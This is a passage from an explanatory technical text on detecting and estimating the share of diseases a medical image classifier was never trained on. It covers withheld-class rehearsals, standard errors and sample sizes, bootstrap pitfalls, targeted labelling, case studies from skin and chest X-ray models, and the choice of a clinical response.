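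Chaudhari and colleagues leave two problems for future work, which are finding a better way to choose the cap and developing a theory of why training the known-class outputs and novelty heads together helps. Joint training raised the AUPRC from 80 to 91 with the weaker SUN397 features, but it made no improvement with CLIP features, where it scored 95 compared with 97 for the novelty heads alone.

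### Three explanations for the same data

The target proportions from the scanner example, 0.20, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.42, have at least three explanations.

| Explanation | Share of A | Share of B | Share of a new disease | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0 | Images of A became less clear |
| New subtype of A | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0 | 29% of A's cases have a form that falls only in the unsure cells |
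| New disease | 0.286 | 0.600 | 0.114 | The new disease falls only in the unsure cells |

In both of the last two rows, 55% of the unfamiliar cases are unsure A and 45% are unsure B. The rows differ only in whether doctors count these cases as A. Depending on the situation, the clinic might recalibrate the scanner, treat the patients for A or investigate an outbreak, but it can't work out which to do from more unlabelled images of the same kind.

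*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit even when every class is known. It studies classifiers that return a set of plausible labels and aim to include the true label in, say, 90% of cases within each class. Each class has a threshold that determines when its label enters the set.

Their proof constructs two target populations that share the same source data and unlabelled target data. In one, a certain class occurs only in a region where the classifier recognises it easily. In the other, the class also occurs in a second region where its scores are worse, so it needs a looser threshold. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, any method without target labels must therefore either miss too many cases in the second population or return unnecessarily large sets in the first.

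The result still allows for methods that assume label shift or another known link between source and target, because such assumptions exclude some of the possible populations. But the analyst has to justify the link using something other than the unlabelled data, or label some target cases.

In Han and colleagues' experiments, setting a separate threshold for each class on source data sometimes helped and sometimes did not, and the researchers could not predict which from the source thresholds alone. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, replacing one shared threshold with separate ones raised coverage of the worst class from 38.7% to 66.9%. When the researchers moved an action-recognition system to a dataset recorded with different sensors, separate thresholds covered only 49.4% of cases overall and almost none in the worst class.

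## Testing the estimate and deciding what to do with it

A monitoring team can check an estimate of the new class's share in three ways. Before deployment, it can test the method on classes it already knows. Once target data arrive, it can calculate how much the estimate would vary between samples, and it can label a few cases. Only labeling can show what the unfamiliar cases are, so the first two checks mainly help the team decide whether an estimate is worth following up.

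### Rehearsal with withheld classes

In a rehearsal, the team treats a known class as if it were new. It removes every case of that class from the source data, retrains the classifier, and builds a mock target set from held-out cases, including cases of the removed class. It then runs the estimator and compares the result with the true share. The team repeats this for each known class, varying its share and the balance among the remaining classes. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* recommends a similar design for testing language models, with whole diseases held out of the training data.

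Retraining is essential because a classifier that has learned to recognise B has features that separate B from the other classes, but it may have none that separate a disease it has never seen.

The team should record the bias (the average signed error) separately from the spread between repetitions. A larger sample reduces the spread but may leave the bias unchanged. The mock target sets should be the same size as the real one, because a method that works on 10,000 cases may fail on 1,000.

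Some mock target sets should contain no new class. In the worked example, if the analyst knows the source distributions exactly, estimates from samples of 1,000 cases with no new class would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.021. One in twenty estimates would exceed 0.034, so a clinic that checked once a month and raised an alarm above that value would have a false alarm about every 20 months.

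*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of cross-validation that suits rehearsals. It splits the known classes in the usual way but keeps all cases of each withheld class together, so the team can tune a method on some withheld classes and test it on others. Ordinary cross-validation splits cases at random, so the same withheld class could appear in both tuning and testing. In the paper's experiments, this design found almost the same significant differences between detectors as a reference set of experiments did, with agreement scores of up to 9.86 out of 10. These results concern the ranking of detectors, and the withheld classes may still not resemble the disease that eventually arrives.

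### Why a rehearsal can flatter the method

Suppose the clinic in the worked example withholds B, and the retrained classifier places A and B in the four cells as before. None of B's cases fall in "confident A", so that cell is still a pure region for A and the estimate is exact. The estimate is also exact if the clinic withholds A instead. The clinic would conclude from these tests that the method has no bias, but if the real new disease overlaps with A as in the earlier example, the estimate will be only half of the disease's true share.

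This problem is likely common. Diseases are on a classifier's list partly because doctors can tell them apart in the available data, but no one has shown that a new disease can be told apart from them in the same way.

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) shows how much a detector's performance depends on the real new class. The paper tuned a detector by withholding between 50 and 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With one network, the average AUROC on five outside datasets stayed between 86.1 and 86.7 however many categories were withheld. However, AUROC was about 73 on the near classes of SSB-Hard and about 95 on the far classes of iNaturalist. The withheld classes were good enough for choosing the settings, but a user could not tell from them which of these results to expect.

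The source of the mock new class also affects the test. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested 24 detectors on medical images. The best one almost perfectly separated its training images of tumour cells from images that differed in cell type, species, scanner and hospital. It did much worse when only the cell type differed, because it had responded largely to differences in how laboratories produced the images. A team that takes its mock new class from another hospital may therefore be testing whether the method detects a change of hospital.

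A rehearsal is more informative if the withheld class comes from the same equipment as the rest and closely resembles a class that remains. The team should look at the worst result as well as the average. The team should not use the bias measured in rehearsals to correct a real estimate, because the real new class may cause a different bias.

### Sampling error and sample size

In the worked example, "confident A" and "confident B" each contain 70% of their own class. If $T$ is the fraction of the $n$ target cases in these two cells together, the estimated new share and its standard error are

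$$\hat\pi_{N} = 1-\frac{T}{0.7}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{0.7}\sqrt{\frac{T(1-T)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 target cases and $T = 0.56$, the estimate is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.022. A 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.24.

This calculation treats 0.7 as exact, but the clinic has to estimate it from source data. With 500 held-out source cases of each class, the standard error rises to 0.028. Beyond some point, collecting more target cases hardly helps, because the error from the source data remains.

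Detecting a small share requires a much larger sample. If the new class makes up 2% of the target data, $T$ is 0.686 and the standard error is about $0.66/\sqrt{n}$. For an estimate of 0.02 to lie two standard errors from zero, the clinic needs about 4,400 target cases. At 1,000 patients a month, that takes more than four months, and the disease may have spread widely by then. Even with 4,400 cases, about half of samples would give an estimate below 0.02, which is less than two standard errors from zero. Doubling the sample would raise the chance of reaching two standard errors to about 80%.

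With 500 held-out source cases per class, source error alone contributes a standard error of about 0.021, which is larger than the share the clinic wants to detect, so no amount of target data would be enough. To bring the total standard error down to 0.01, the clinic would need, for example, 8,800 target cases and 4,400 held-out source cases per class.

### The bootstrap and its limits

Few estimators have such a simple formula for their standard error, but the bootstrap is a general alternative. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and runs the estimator on it. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates serves as an interval. Resampling both the source and target data captures both kinds of error. For the two fixed cells above, this would give a standard error of about 0.028.

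The bootstrap is less reliable for estimators that search for the smallest ratio. In the earlier case with 100 equally likely bins and no new class, the emptiest bin typically held about 3 cases, which gave an estimated new share of about 0.7. Resampling adds more random variation, so the emptiest bin in each bootstrap sample typically holds about 1 case. The bootstrap estimates would centre on about 0.9, and the interval would run from roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which excludes the true share of zero.

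The problem can persist even with a few large regions. After the correction for label shift, both confident cells in the worked example have a true ratio of 0.80. With 1,000 target cases, an estimator that always chose the lower observed ratio would overestimate the new class's share by about 0.03 on average. More data would shrink this error, but the interval would narrow at about the same rate, so it could stay off-centre.

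An analyst can avoid this by choosing the region on one half of the held-out data and calculating the ratio and its interval on the other half. The ordinary bootstrap then works because the region doesn't depend on the second half. Halving the data makes the standard error about 40% larger. Liu and colleagues' likelihood-ratio intervals don't require a search for a region, but they depend on the formula of the density ratio model.

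No interval of this kind covers the failure of an assumption, such as a new disease that overlaps with A.

### Labelling cases where the new class should be

Labels from the target data can reveal such a failure. The obvious method is to label 100 patients at random. If 20% have the new disease, the share estimated from these labels has a standard error of 0.040.

The clinic can do better by using the estimate to decide whom to examine. In the worked example, all of the new class should be in the two unsure cells, which hold 27% and 17% of the patients. Suppose doctors examine 60 randomly chosen patients from "unsure A" and 40 from "unsure B". If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the fractions with the new disease in each group, the estimated share is

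$$0.27\,p_1 + 0.17\,p_2.$$

The true fractions are 0.593 and 0.235, so the standard error is 0.021. Random labelling would need about 380 patients to match this. The best split would be about 65 and 35, but it would barely lower the standard error. With 1,000 target cases, sampling error in the cell shares would raise the standard error only to 0.022.

The gain depends on the confident cells containing no cases of the new disease, so the clinic also has to label some patients there. If doctors examine 100 of them and find no new disease, they can be 95% confident that at most 3% of patients in these cells have it. Because these cells hold 56% of all patients, the cases missed there could still amount to up to 1.7% of all patients. In the earlier overlap example, labeling a few dozen patients from "confident A" would almost certainly have revealed the new disease there.

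The labels also help distinguish a new disease from a change in how known diseases look. If a new scanner has blurred the images of A, doctors will find only A, and no new disease, in the unsure cells.

Reliable labels can be hard to get. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a contest that withheld six chest X-ray findings from training, including goitre and scoliosis. For an external test, the organisers picked 159 X-rays that might show one of the six. At least two radiologists confirmed the finding in only 79. If a clinic relied on one quick reading of each X-ray, its labelling errors could therefore be larger than the sampling error it had worked to reduce.

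Checking the classifier on every class takes more labels than estimating one share. Han and colleagues propose a labelled audit to set the class thresholds of their prediction sets. With three classes, a coverage target of 90% and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 46 labelled cases of each class before it can set a useful threshold. If one class makes up 2% of patients, a clinic labelling at random would have to examine about 2,300 patients to expect 46 cases of that class.

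### Medical systems that met untrained diseases

In the 2019 skin contest, a quarter of the test images came from categories absent from the training data. Developers knew that such categories would appear but were given no labelled examples of them, and had to mark these images with a ninth label. Combalia and colleagues report that the 25 best algorithms gave this label to only 11% of these images on average, about what random guessing among nine labels would achieve. The top algorithm gave it to 1.6%, although its developers had added outside pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts as examples of the ninth category.

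A simple tally of the algorithms' labels can be calculated from the class counts and average error rates. The algorithms would have given the ninth label to about 5% of all test images, a fifth of the true share, and nearly half of those images showed a known disease. They would also have labelled about 1,760 images as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, when only 975 showed it. Many images of conditions absent from training showed scars and inflamed skin, which are pink like this cancer.

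Some later work avoids the difficulty by removing the unknown images from the test set. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* did this because its method was designed for the eight trained categories, so its results do not show how the method would perform in a clinic that sees other conditions.

Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, tested a system on a simulated new disease, tuberculosis, and a real one, COVID-19. They trained the system to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, using about 250,000 images from Indian hospitals, and removed all known cases of tuberculosis. COVID-19 was absent because the images came from before the pandemic or from patients without it. The system's AUROC was 95 and 97 on two tuberculosis datasets but only 68 and 65 on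 two COVID-19 datasets.

Much of this gap came from the comparison groups. Patients who tested negative for COVID-19 often had other abnormalities, and the system correctly flagged many of them. For detecting any abnormality, its AUROC was 86 on the COVID-19 datasets and between 91 and 93 on the tuberculosis datasets. A rehearsal that compares a withheld disease mainly with healthy patients will therefore show better performance than a deployment in which most patients are ill.

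The same results show why a count of flagged cases is a poor estimate of a class's share. In the larger COVID-19 dataset, 32% of patients had the disease, but the system flagged 94% of the images at a threshold designed to miss few cases and 14% at one designed to avoid false alarms.

A higher score can also be misleading. *COVID-19-CT-CXR* trained a detector on 37,829 X-rays without COVID-19 and reported an AUROC of 83 on 184 images with the disease and 184 without. But the COVID-19 images came from journal articles and the others from a hospital collection, so the score may partly reflect differences between the sources rather than the disease.

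Evidence from tumour diagnosis is more encouraging. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* collected 33 samples of tumour types absent from training, all of which a classifier already in clinical use had got wrong. The paper's detector separated them from known types with an AUROC of 97.6. A test with brain tumours as the new class for a sarcoma classifier had given 97.5, so in this case that test predicted the clinical result well. But the 33 samples were chosen because one classifier failed on them, so they can't be used to estimate how often such tumours appear.

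These studies evaluated classifiers and detectors. The medical tests of share estimators used classes that the researchers had withheld themselves. Examples include the tests by Garg and colleagues on skin and breast images and the cytometry experiment by Dussap and colleagues.

### Drift alarms and monitoring guidance

Many hospitals that monitor a model track its accuracy, which can miss a new disease. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The average AUROC of their classifier, which predicted 14 findings, barely changed during the first wave. A statistical test that compared recent images and classifier outputs with earlier ones detected a change, but only after a delay.

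The delay fits the sample sizes calculated above. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the proportion of male patients, the test detected nothing with 500 images. With 4,000, it reached significance only at a 40% increase. Sensitivity also varied in ways they could not explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered the test, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65 to do so.

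An alarm of this kind does not identify the cause of a change or estimate the share of a new class. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers without changing any of their outputs. A monitor of the internal features raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. When they altered the images instead, for example by blurring or darkening them, the alarm rates were 97% for the feature monitor and 52% for the output monitor. The alarms were a poor guide to how much the predictions had worsened. Both classifiers had fallen short of the study's accuracy standard before any alteration, so the exact rates may not apply to a good clinical system.

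Kore and colleagues describe technical and regulatory guidelines that require hospitals to evaluate a deployed medical AI model thoroughly on their own patients and to keep monitoring it. Badea and colleagues add that current guidance stresses linking monitoring to a response declared in advance. As described in these papers, neither duty is specific to diseases outside the training set, so a hospital could track accuracy on the 14 trained findings every month and still overlook a fifteenth. The hospital would have to add the missing details to its own plan, including the estimated share that triggers labelling, who examines the patients, and who may switch the model off.

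### Choosing a response

The clinic must first decide what to report. If labels support the pure regions in the worked example, it can report that 20% of patients have a disease outside the list, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 26%, including source error. Without labels, it should report only a lower bound, which here is 15% of patients at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the known diseases look as they did in training.

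Suspending prevalence corrections requires less evidence, because it is easy to do and to reverse. In the example, BBSE would report 475 cases of A when there are 300. An estimate above the alarm level of 3.4% is enough reason to stop publishing such figures and adjusting the classifier with them while doctors examine some patients. But the original classifier is no safer for the unfamiliar cases. It gives A a probability of 0.67 in the "unsure A" cell, where only 22% of patients have A, so the clinic should also stop acting automatically on predictions in that cell.

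Those patients can go to a doctor instead. Referring everyone in the two unsure cells would require 440 extra examinations per 1,000 patients and reach all 200 people with the new disease, or about two examinations per new case. If only 2% of patients had the new disease, the clinic would refer 314 patients to find 20, or about 16 examinations per new case. Early in an outbreak, a clinic with few doctors may do better to examine a random sample of these patients than to refer them all.

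Doctors need more than the image to establish that a disease is new, and may need a biopsy or laboratory test. In the skin contest, dermatologists who saw only the pictures recognised 26% of the images from classes absent from training as belonging to none of the eight categories, compared with 6% for the algorithms on the same comparison.

Once doctors have identified the disease, the clinic can collect labels and retrain. The 100 targeted labels in the example would include about 45 cases of N, compared with 20 among 100 random ones. If the clinic examines a larger share of the cases in some cells than in others, it has to weight the cases to compensate, or the classifier will learn from an unrepresentative sample of the disease. After retraining, N is a known class, and the clinic can use BBSE and MLLS again unless something else new has appeared.

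A general "other" class, added before anyone has examples of the real disease, is a poor substitute for a class trained on such examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

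Retraining with N is the wrong response if the labels show that a known disease has changed in appearance. The clinic may then need to recalibrate the scanner or collect new examples of the known diseases. Kore and colleagues also list taking the model offline, retiring it and replacing it as options. If the clinic retrains with N, it can use N in its next rehearsal as an example of a disease that was new when it arrived.
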